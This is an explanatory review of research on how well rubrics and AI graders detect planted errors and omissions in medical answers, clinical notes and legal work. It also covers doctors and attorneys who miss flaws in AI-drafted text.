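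The seriousness of an error did not determine whether it lowered the score. Reviewers unanimously judged under-triage, wrong doses and wrong thresholds capable of changing a patient's care. The rubrics detected under-triage better than any other error, but they detected wrong doses and wrong thresholds no better than chance. About four in five wrong doses left the HealthBench score the same or higher. After the rough correction for chance, the error itself seems to have lowered the score for about 8 per cent of wrong doses and 4 per cent of wrong thresholds.

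### Why the rubrics missed wrong doses and thresholds

Farrow and colleagues calculated paired AUROC for individual criteria instead of whole scores, to compare the criteria that physicians wrote for a single question with the 34 consensus criteria, which many questions share. Paired AUROC was 0.61 for question-specific criteria about the altered content and 0.54 for the consensus criteria, which are more generic. For question-specific criteria about something else, it was close to chance at 0.51, as it should be.

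The gap was wider for wrong thresholds, where relevant specific criteria scored 0.64 and generic ones 0.50. The two kinds of criteria did about equally well on treatment errors. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1 can identify broadly wrong treatments using only a general accuracy criterion, but doesn't reliably produce the exact number at which a doctor should act.

Even 0.61 is low for a criterion that is supposed to cover the error, since it means the criterion favoured the original only 22 percentage points more often than the damaged copy. Part of the reason may be a loose definition of relevance. For a dosage error, the researchers counted a criterion as relevant if it referred to the drug. A criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" would therefore count, even though an answer with ten times the safe dose would meet it. If so, even fewer rubrics cover the dose itself than the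 counts of relevant criteria suggest.

The number of criteria also matters, though less than one might expect. HealthBench averages 11.45 criteria per question in this experiment and HealthBench Professional only 2.16, so an error in a HealthBench Professional answer has far fewer criteria it could affect. Farrow and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the many ties on HealthBench Professional. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and graders, and within HealthBench, longer rubrics distinguished the two versions only slightly better. Paired AUROC was 0.573 with 2 to 6 criteria and 0.597 with 16 to 31. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the original scored higher in only 68 per cent of the untied pairs under the longest rubrics, compared with 88 per cent under the shortest.

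The wording of the criteria may add to the ties on HealthBench Professional. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined the benchmark's 1,135 physician-written criteria, many of which give full points for "at least one of the following". They could split 219 of these into their parts, and in 52 cases an answer had earned full points by satisfying just one part. Under such a criterion, an answer that would otherwise satisfy two parts can get one wrong and still earn full points. When they turned the parts into separate criteria, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. The order of the six models did not change, so the problem affects the meaning of the scores more than the ranking. They also note that the physician may have intended "at least one".

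Dixit and Hosseini also had five language models look for requirements missing from the rubrics. By majority vote, the models found at least one in 89.1 per cent of conversations. This is weaker evidence than the planted errors, because the models often disagreed about which rubrics were defective, and because one can nearly always think of something else a good answer might include.

### A test with more specific rubrics

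Farrow and colleagues also ran a test that varied the rubric and kept the errors fixed, because HealthBench can't show the effect of much more detailed rubrics. They used MedHallu, a collection of 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one. The correct answers come from the abstracts of research papers, and a language model wrote the false ones to resemble them (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Three other models then tried to tell the correct answers from the false ones. A false answer counts as hard if it fooled all three, medium if it fooled two and easy if it fooled one.

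Many of the correct answers contain phrases such as "our findings", which would give them away. The researchers removed these and kept 490 pairs. They then compared three rubrics:

- a fixed list of 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy and relevance, which they wrote themselves
- rubrics from OpenRubrics, a model that writes about eight criteria for each question but keeps them general
- rubrics from RubricHub, a procedure that writes about 29 criteria for each question and names particular facts.

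| Rubric | Graded by Qwen3-14B | Graded by Llama 3 70B | Graded by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed general list | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

The figures are paired AUROC over all 490 pairs. With the general list, the result depended heavily on the grader, and on the hard pairs the weakest grader tended to score the false answers higher (0.397). With RubricHub, the three graders had similar results, presumably because the rubric supplied facts the weaker models lacked.

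Writing a new rubric for every question was not enough by itself. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the fixed list, which at least had three criteria for checking facts. Stating the relevant fact in the rubric seems to help, as does using a grader with that knowledge.

To test this, the researchers had a model sort the RubricHub criteria for the 195 hard pairs, and it classified 79 per cent as checks on a specific fact. Removing these lowered paired AUROC from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6 to 39 per cent. These changes probably overstate the importance of facts, because the removal also shortened the rubrics by about four-fifths, and shorter rubrics produce more ties whatever they contain. A fairer test would have compared these results with those from removing the same number of criteria at random. Still, among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, the factual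 ones were about twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the false one.

MedHallu is also an unusually easy setting for a detailed rubric. RubricHub had the rest of the abstract that the correct answer came from, and a small model that only checked whether that text supported each answer did nearly as well as the rubrics. A physician who writes criteria before seeing any answers has no such text to work from. Even so, on the hard pairs GPT-4.1 scored the false answer higher than the correct one 19 per cent of the time.

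### What changed with other graders

Models applied every rubric in these experiments, so some of the missed errors could be due to the grader, GPT-4.1 (April 2025), rather than the rubrics. Regrading with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 helps to separate the two explanations. On 2,039 pairs with edits by a different model, overall paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.656 with Gemini and 0.619 with GLM.

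| Error type | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional diagnosis | 0.512 | 0.780 | 0.634 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 0.591 | 0.722 | 0.608 |
| Under-triage | 0.686 | 0.851 | 0.740 |
| Dosage error | 0.555 | 0.630 | 0.578 |
| Threshold error | 0.549 | 0.539 | 0.537 |

With the same physicians' criteria, GPT-4.1 detected unsupported extra diagnoses no better than chance, while Gemini did well above chance, so the problem there was the grader. Neither model detected wrong thresholds, which suggests that the problem was the rubric. Results for wrong doses fell between these two cases.

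All three graders gave the same outcome for only 37.7 per cent of pairs. Most disagreements were between a tie and a win or loss, and marking a single criterion differently is enough to cause one. The graders also agreed less on the generic criteria than on the question-specific ones.

No physician used the rubrics to regrade the answers with planted errors. Under a general accuracy criterion, an expert who knows the right dose might fail an answer that GPT-4.1 passes.

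Errors were also harder to detect in better answers. When the researchers repeated the HealthBench test with answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model, the original answer scored higher than the version with the planted error in 46.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 30.8 per cent for o3. The weaker model's answers were less than half as long, but the researchers estimate that length explains well under half of this gap, and they have not explained the rest. The result is concerning because people are more likely to rely on the better model.

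### Two remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add criteria that name the errors. Farrow and colleagues made a rubric from their 13 error types, at −7 points each. With it, GPT-4.1 caught most fabricated studies but few wrong doses or omissions. It marked the right criterion for 59.5 per cent of the additional diagnoses, which the physicians' rubrics had mostly missed, but for only 16.7 per cent of wrong thresholds and 1.4 per cent of overgeneralisations. For under-triage the figure was 43.6 per cent, although the physicians' rubrics had lowered the score in 72.8 per cent of such pairs. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that a general warning about urgency works less well than a physician's criterion about a particular patient.

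False alarms were rare for most error types, at under 2 per cent of the original answers. The exception was failure to seek information, which GPT-4.1 marked in about 45 per cent of them, making that criterion useless. The low rate for fabricated evidence is also misleading, because GPT-4.1 classed real studies as fabricated too, including 8 out of 10 from before 2024. Such a rubric could penalise answers for citing genuine research. A more basic limitation is that the rubric's author must know in advance what kinds of error to expect. In this experiment, the criteria covered exactly the types of error that had been planted.

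For the other remedy, which doesn't need a list, the researchers had GPT-4.1 split each answer into separate claims (about 32 on average), search the web for each one and judge whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, excluding omissions because they leave no claim to check. GPT-4.1 extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7 per cent of cases and flagged 87.5 per cent of those as unsupported. Overall, it caught about 78 per cent of the errors that the rubrics had missed, and about 83 per cent of the wrong doses among them.

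However, it also flagged the corresponding unedited claim in 55.3 per cent of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals. But the instructions told GPT-4.1 to reject any claim that the search results didn't address, even if it would otherwise have rated the claim true, which made false alarms likely. If it flagged claims throughout an answer at that rate, a physician would have to check about 18 warnings per answer.

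A better source of evidence might reduce the false alarms. The researchers considered MedScore, a fact-checking method that can use a library of medical texts, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, and they could not afford to check them all. Planting the errors was much cheaper. Generating, editing and grading the answers for all three benchmarks cost $1,136 in model fees, so the developers of a medical rubric could afford to run the same test before relying on its scores.

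## Missing content in clinical notes, and doctors who approved flawed drafts

An omission is hard to grade because the answer contains no wrong sentence to mark. The grader has to know what should be there and notice that it is missing. GPT-4.1 rarely caught the omissions that Farrow and colleagues planted, even when a criterion covered them. Clinical notes allow a cleaner test because the grader can find missing content by comparing the note with a transcript of the consultation, without outside medical knowledge.

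Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran this test on the kind of note written by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. In three earlier audits they cite, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of the errors in scribes' notes. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed one of the methods they recommend, but they have released the test notes and prompts.

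### Removing one fact from a note

A grader that uses a clinician's note as the standard for a scribe's note on the same consultation will accept any omission the two notes share. The researchers had a model compare 98 clinicians' notes, from two public collections of mock consultations, with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and more than half of these discrepancies were missing facts. Many of the gaps may be acceptable in practice, because the audit was strict and the notes in one collection are brief by design.

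The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, then used three more model checks to find unsupported or trivial items. For consultations the researchers had written themselves, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed by hand. They then corrected the clinicians' notes to include the important facts, and made copies with one fact removed.

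Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed the checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the edited note no longer read naturally. The final test had 293 pairs with an omission and, for comparison, 202 pairs with a false statement added or a true one altered. The fact is gone entirely in 150 of the omissions, a fragment remains in 86, and the note still states the fact elsewhere in 57.

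### Graders that catch false statements but miss absent ones

The researchers built eight versions of a model grader. Some only checked that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked for important omissions. Each gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and graded either once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model without extended reasoning, to match the cost limits of commercial use.

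The table gives results for three of the eight versions and for two methods that first list the facts in the transcript. Paired AUROC is calculated as before, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns are more relevant in practice, because a grader sees only one note and has no complete copy to compare it with.

| Grader | AUROC, false statements | AUROC, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
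|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checks support and completeness, yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checks support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists facts, then checks each in a separate step | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks facts within one prompt, with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

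All eight versions of the grader detected false statements much better than omissions. With a yes/no question about completeness, the grader flagged more omissions, but it also flagged them in about a third of the complete notes, so its warnings were of little use. Repeated votes and an automatic search for better prompts didn't help much either.

The result depends partly on the model. The researchers also gave two of the same prompts to a Gemini model. With one prompt, it flagged about 20 per cent of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6 per cent of the complete ones. With both prompts, it still did far better on false statements (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68).

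Fox and colleagues explain the difference by what the note gives the grader to check. If a note records an examination that never took place, the grader can look for that examination in the transcript. If a note leaves out the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, nothing in the note points to the omission, so the grader would have to check every fact in the transcript against the note. A presence criterion such as "records the clindamycin allergy" lets the grader check for the allergy directly, but the rubric will include that criterion only if its author thought of the allergy.

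### Listing the facts first

Two methods made the grader write its own checklist. In the first, one model call lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 on average. A second call drops weak items and rates the severity of the rest, and a third marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note. The method flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second method does everything in one prompt, found by the automatic search, and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. It failed under the original settings and worked only when the researchers gave the model room to reason.

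The single prompt caught more omissions and cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but the separate steps identify the missing fact. The single prompt detected 58.9 per cent of the omissions that the benchmark classed as critical, and the separate steps detected 39.7 per cent. Both methods are improvements, but even the single prompt misses nearly two thirds of all notes with omissions.

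A checklist helps more when the grader must judge each item separately. On a subset of 131 omissions, the researchers gave an ordinary grader the list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Its paired AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.634, while a grader that had to give a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounted for about 30 per cent of the gain, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

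How the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. With 38 equally weighted facts, one missing fact lowers the share present by only 2.6 percentage points. Complete notes averaged 95.3 per cent on this measure, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9 per cent. When the researchers flagged notes with a low share, they caught 7.6 per cent of the omissions. When they flagged any note with a critical fact judged absent, they caught 20.6 per cent. Both methods used the same verdicts and flagged 2.1 per cent of complete notes. Rubrics that add up points have the same weakness as averaging.

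Checking each fact separately also made the first method worse at detecting false statements, because a note can include an invented examination and still contain every listed fact. Neither method handled omissions well when the note still stated the missing fact elsewhere. The first flagged none of these 57 notes and the second flagged 4. The surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a doctor who reads only the relevant section would miss it, although one could argue that such notes aren't deficient.

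The flag rates changed a lot on real notes. A separate audit had verified omissions in 87 of 261 notes by three commercial scribes. The first method flagged 51.7 per cent of those 87 notes, but also 22.4 per cent of the notes in which the audit had verified no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1 and 44.2 per cent, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2 and 5.2 per cent, so anyone using it would need to recalibrate it on their own notes.

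### Deciding whether a missing fact matters

The first method needs severity grades because no real note records everything. When the researchers extended its rule to moderately important facts, it caught 59.0 per cent of the omissions but flagged 35.7 per cent of the complete notes.

Models disagreed about severity when they had no rubric. Two successive generations of one model family graded 171 of what the researchers call traps, points in a consultation where a scribe could plausibly leave something out, change a dose or invent a finding. The two models gave the same grade 66 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.177 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31). The disagreement was mostly in one direction. One model put 52 traps in the middle grade, and the other graded 37 of those as critical.

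The researchers then wrote a severity rubric with three grades: critical, supporting and peripheral. An item is critical if the error, left uncorrected, would plausibly lead a competent GP to act differently, or if it removes a safety net, such as an allergy warning. An item is supporting if neither applies but the error materially weakens the note as a record. Everything else is peripheral. A grader who is torn between two grades chooses the lower one.

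Two models from different families used this rubric to grade 683 traps, 211 from consultations the researchers wrote and 472 that a model extracted from other transcripts. The kappa between the two models was 0.662 (0.59 to 0.73). Comparing this with 0.177 probably exaggerates the rubric's effect, because the graders and the traps had also changed. When the researchers repeated the original, harder comparison with the rubric, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

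One model family also graded more harshly with the rubric, rating 64 per cent of the 472 extracted traps as critical, compared with 51 per cent without it. This makes the clinicians' checks important.

An independent clinician used the rubric to grade 12 errors from real scribes' notes, matching the existing grade on 9 and coming within one grade on the other 3. A physician among the paper's authors graded another 20 errors, matching on 16 and coming within one grade on the other 4. This agreement suggests that people can apply the rubric fairly consistently. One of the two leaned strict and the other lenient, which suggests that the rubric itself isn't biased in either direction.

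The severity grades that trigger the first method's flags did less well. The physician author re-graded ten flagged facts without seeing the model's grades and called only one critical. On a second look with more context, the physician called six critical. All ten were clinically material, but the model's "critical" grade seems about one level too severe.

The same physician also read ten notes on which the first method and the best ordinary grader gave opposite verdicts, and agreed with the first method every time. This supports the method, but the sample is small and the physician had designed the study. Nobody outside the research team has checked the graders' verdicts on individual notes.

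### Omissions in medical advice

Medical advice has no transcript to check it against, so someone has to decide beforehand what a good answer should include. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) did this for 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models generated good and bad actions, which physicians merged and checked, leaving 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9. An answer should include actions rated 7 or higher and avoid those rated 3 or lower. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, counts as potentially severe harm.

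One study examined 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and more than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

Gemini models checked the answers against the list of actions. Their marks agreed with three physicians' marks at a kappa of 0.80, about the same as the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). This is consistent with the finding from clinical notes that model graders perform better when someone has listed each item that could be missing. However, the kappa covers all marks, so it doesn't show how well the models detect omissions.

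The reported share of omissions may be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues found that the grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might provide anyway.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. This guards against treating the lack of a desirable detail as a dangerous omission, but it also means that an omission rated severe by two physicians and moderate by the third is recorded as moderate.

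*IatroBench* (2026) similarly found that all six models it covered had a higher average score for harm by omission than for harm by a wrong statement or instruction. Claude Opus did the scoring and was also one of the six, with the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. AI assistance improved the plans' scores on the same kind of rubric, but the physicians also often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had raised in the chat. Had they included all of these actions, their plans would have scored higher than both what they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers. Some may have left out counselling or follow-up because they didn't see it as their job.

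### Doctors who sent flawed drafts

Doctors can also accept too much of what a model writes. In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them where necessary. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors:

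- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, yet 90 per cent of them considered the drafts trustworthy and 75 per cent considered them safe to use. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35 to 45 per cent) sent each flawed draft without any edits, so at least four others must have edited it but left the error in.

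Fox and colleagues note that these doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They suggest that omissions are particularly hard for model graders to catch, but not for reviewers in general. Four drafts are too few to support this, because the errors, which included a misspelt drug name and a missed emergency, also differed in subject and in how obvious they were.

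Experience seems to help doctors catch wrong suggestions, but not enough to make their review reliable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were image categories rather than language model text, and they were probably wrong more often than those of a real product.

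Training physicians to use language models doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

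Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases would have fallen by about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap may come from losing correct advice rather than from receiving wrong advice.

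The miss rates in these studies don't apply directly to rubric grading, because the doctors reviewing messages were trying to answer patients and had no criteria to check. A criterion such as "tells the parent to seek emergency care" would probably have helped many of them catch the missed ketoacidosis. But when no criterion covers an error, such as the outdated vaccination advice, an expert grader has to notice it unprompted, much as these doctors had to.

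The trial in Pakistan also used rubric grading. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses with an expert-validated rubric, and they gave clearly lower scores to the group that had received flawed advice. Expert grading can therefore detect the effect of planted errors, at least on average and in prepared cases where the correct diagnosis is known in advance.

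## Attorneys who scored legal work with a rubric and then by comparison

Experts can also grade without a rubric by pairwise comparison, in which they read two answers to the same task and choose the better one. This lets them object to an error that no rubric's writer foresaw. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys grade legal work both ways. The comparisons matched the researchers' intended order of quality much more closely than the rubric scores did. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the answers, so the results show how well each method separates stronger work from weaker, but not which false statements the attorneys missed.

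The researchers, based mainly at Stanford, worked with two companies. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, supplied the tasks and rubrics. Snorkel AI, which supplies expert-labelled data, recruited most of the attorneys.

### What a legal rubric rewards and penalises

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, Harvey's benchmark. According to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), the company's lawyers derived them from time entries, the records law firms keep of billable work. Yang and colleagues used 30 of the tasks, 16 about business transactions and 14 about litigation. In one, a model receives five trial exhibits and has to write a chronology and point out conflicts, gaps and ambiguities. The rubric for that task has 12 criteria, while the rubric for an email telling a client what it may not do between signing and closing a deal has 26.

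The rubric points come from criteria that check whether an answer includes particular content. One task asks for the most important facts in a deposition, the sworn testimony of a witness before trial. Its rubric gives points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript, as Russell Yang explained in a talk reproduced in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026). These criteria are easy to check, but an answer can quote the right phrases and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

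Absence criteria deduct points for each occurrence of a hallucination, irrelevant material, or the wrong tone or length. The score uses the same formula as HealthBench. Harvey justifies the deductions by the effort a person needs to correct the errors. That is reasonable if the lawyer finds an invented case, but one that nobody notices can harm the client far out of proportion to the effort of deleting it.

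Harvey calculates a separate source score, the share of correct statements that the answer supports with an accurate source. An answer can therefore get full marks for content without giving the reader any way to verify it.

### How the attorneys graded

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment (a willingness to take positions) and nuance. The researchers produced three levels of quality by setting all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level.

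The 51 attorneys had a median of 10 years' experience. Each attorney received three answers to each task, one at each level, without knowing which was which. They either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs. Attorneys alternated between the methods from task to task, so nobody graded the same task both ways. This gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices, or about 17 scores per level and 17 choices per pair of levels for each task.

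The attorneys had to pick a winner even when two answers seemed equally good. The instructions limited each evaluation to 20 minutes and allowed attorneys to skim the source documents, some of which were more than 100 pages long. With either method, an attorney could miss that an answer misstated a contract because they hadn't read the relevant clause.

### Rank correlation with three answers

Yang and colleagues pooled all the attorneys' grades for a task, ranked the three levels and compared this ranking with the intended one. For rubrics, they ranked the levels by average score. For comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength so that:

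probability that level A beats level B = exp(strength of A) ÷ (exp(strength of A) + exp(strength of B))

If A's strength is 0.7 higher than B's, for example, A wins about 67 per cent of the time.

They measured the match between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items. With three items, the formula reduces to 1 minus a quarter of the sum, and there are only six possible orders:

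| Order from worst to best | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate, good, excellent | 0 | 1 |
| Good, intermediate, excellent | 2 | 0.5 |
| Intermediate, excellent, good | 2 | 0.5 |
| Good, excellent, intermediate | 6 | −0.5 |
| Excellent, intermediate, good | 6 | −0.5 |
| Excellent, good, intermediate | 8 | −1 |

In the second row, for instance, the good and intermediate answers each move one place, so the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Without ties, the correlation for a single task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and it averages 0 across random orders.

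Over the 30 tasks, the mean rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The difference was 0.758 (95% interval 0.494 to 1.021). The number of tasks in which each pair of levels came out in the intended order is easier to interpret:

| Intended order | Comparisons, of 30 tasks | Rubric scores, of 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 | 18 |
| Excellent above good | 25 | 16 |
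| Excellent above intermediate | 29 | 17 |

A coin toss would get about 15 right in each row. In 13 of the 30 tasks, the average rubric score for the "excellent" answers was lower than or equal to the score for the "intermediate" ones.

### One attorney's choice against the pooled result

Individual attorneys did much worse than 0.908 suggests. They chose the answer from the higher level in 66.9 per cent of comparisons. When they used rubrics, they gave that answer the higher score in 54.2 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, a difference of 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6).

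Pooling explains why these figures are so much closer together than the rank correlations. If 17 attorneys choose independently and each has a 66.9 per cent chance of preferring the better answer, a majority will prefer it about 93 per cent of the time. The comparisons got 82 of the 90 pairs of levels right, or 91 per cent. Yang pointed out in the talk that even attorneys who were right only 51 per cent of the time would reach a rank correlation of 1 if there were enough of them. Pooling strengthened the signal here because more than half of the attorneys favoured the intended answer, whereas in the medical example a majority vote hid errors that fewer than half of the physicians noticed.

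Adding more graders doesn't correct a rubric in the same way, because the average score settles on whatever the rubric rewards.

Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score. But comparing every pair saves time only when there are few answers, because three answers make three pairs and ten make 45. At the median times, comparing every pair of ten answers would take about 86 minutes, while scoring each answer would take about 47. Researchers can compare only some of the pairs and use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the rest, though the results are less precise.

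### Agreement between attorneys

The study offers little evidence on whether two attorneys would grade the same text alike, because with 50 versions at each level they rarely saw the same one. Two attorneys scored the same answer with the rubric in 206 cases, but they overlapped on only three comparisons. Inter-rater agreement on the rubric scores was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate.

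For comparisons, the researchers instead checked whether attorneys preferred the same level when they judged different versions of it. Two attorneys favoured the same level 55.3 per cent of the time, only a little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. If each attorney independently had a 66.9 per cent chance of choosing the higher level, two attorneys would agree with probability 0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557, almost exactly the observed rate. One attorney's choice is therefore a poor predictor of another's. Comparisons are a reasonable way to rank models over many judgments, but a firm that asks one partner to choose between two memos shouldn't expect the reliability that a correlation of 0.908 implies.

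Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) argues that the quality of legal work is contested and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. If so, some tasks have no single correct ranking of responses.

### Were the excellent answers better, or only longer?

The intended order is uncertain because it comes from the words in a prompt. To check it, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to choose between answers from neighbouring levels. It chose "excellent" over "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" over "intermediate" in 67. Other versions of this test agreed with the intended order up to 90 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose a more ambiguous one so that the attorneys' task would not be trivial. A partner at a large law firm also found the differences plausible. In many pairs, though, the answer from the higher level may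 have been no better, and an attorney who preferred the other one may have been right. The check was also a pairwise comparison, so it doesn't show whether comparisons or rubrics measure quality better.

Length is a more serious problem. The "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, so a grader who always chose the longer answer would have been right more often than any of the attorneys.

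Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by bringing back 12 of the attorneys for 300 further comparisons. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite its weaker rival to be longer than it by as much as the rival had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and its rival 1,000, the new rival had about 3,000. The attorneys had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3 per cent of these pairs, but they preferred it in 43.7 per cent against the longer rivals.

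To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed:

- before: 50 + quality + length = 70.3
- after: 50 + quality − length = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives 13.3 percentage points for length, which leaves 7.0 for everything else. Length therefore accounts for about 66 per cent of the original advantage over chance, but the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the remaining share is 5.8 to 56.5 per cent.

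With length balanced, this model predicts that attorneys would prefer the excellent answer 57 per cent of the time, not far above the 54.2 per cent for rubrics. This doesn't show that comparison's advantage over rubrics disappears, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the longer competing answers. But a fair estimate of the advantage is probably much smaller than the headline result.

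The length effect may not be entirely bias. A longer memo may deal with an exception that a shorter one ignores, and a model told to write 3,000 words may add useful analysis as well as padding. The size of the gap also mattered less than a simple preference for length would suggest. In the original comparisons, attorneys chose the higher level 64.0 per cent of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7 per cent when it was largest.

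Preferences varied with experience, which is another reason for caution. Attorneys with 4 to 7 years in practice preferred the higher level in 74.3 per cent of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years, of whom there were only seven, did so in 55.7 per cent. The senior attorneys may have been less impressed by long answers or had a different idea of excellent work from the one in the prompt.

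### Model graders and the deductions

The researchers gave the same grading tasks to eight language models, and all eight graded better by comparison than with a rubric. The table shows how often the attorneys and four of the models favoured the answer from the higher level.

| Grader | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
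| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The high figures for the Claude models aren't good evidence that they judge legal work better than attorneys. A Claude model wrote the answers, and other Claude models may recognise the kind of answer it writes when told to be excellent. They may also favour longer answers.

With the rubrics, all four models did worse than chance, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers found out why. It gave the better answers slightly more points for content but also took more points away:

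| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

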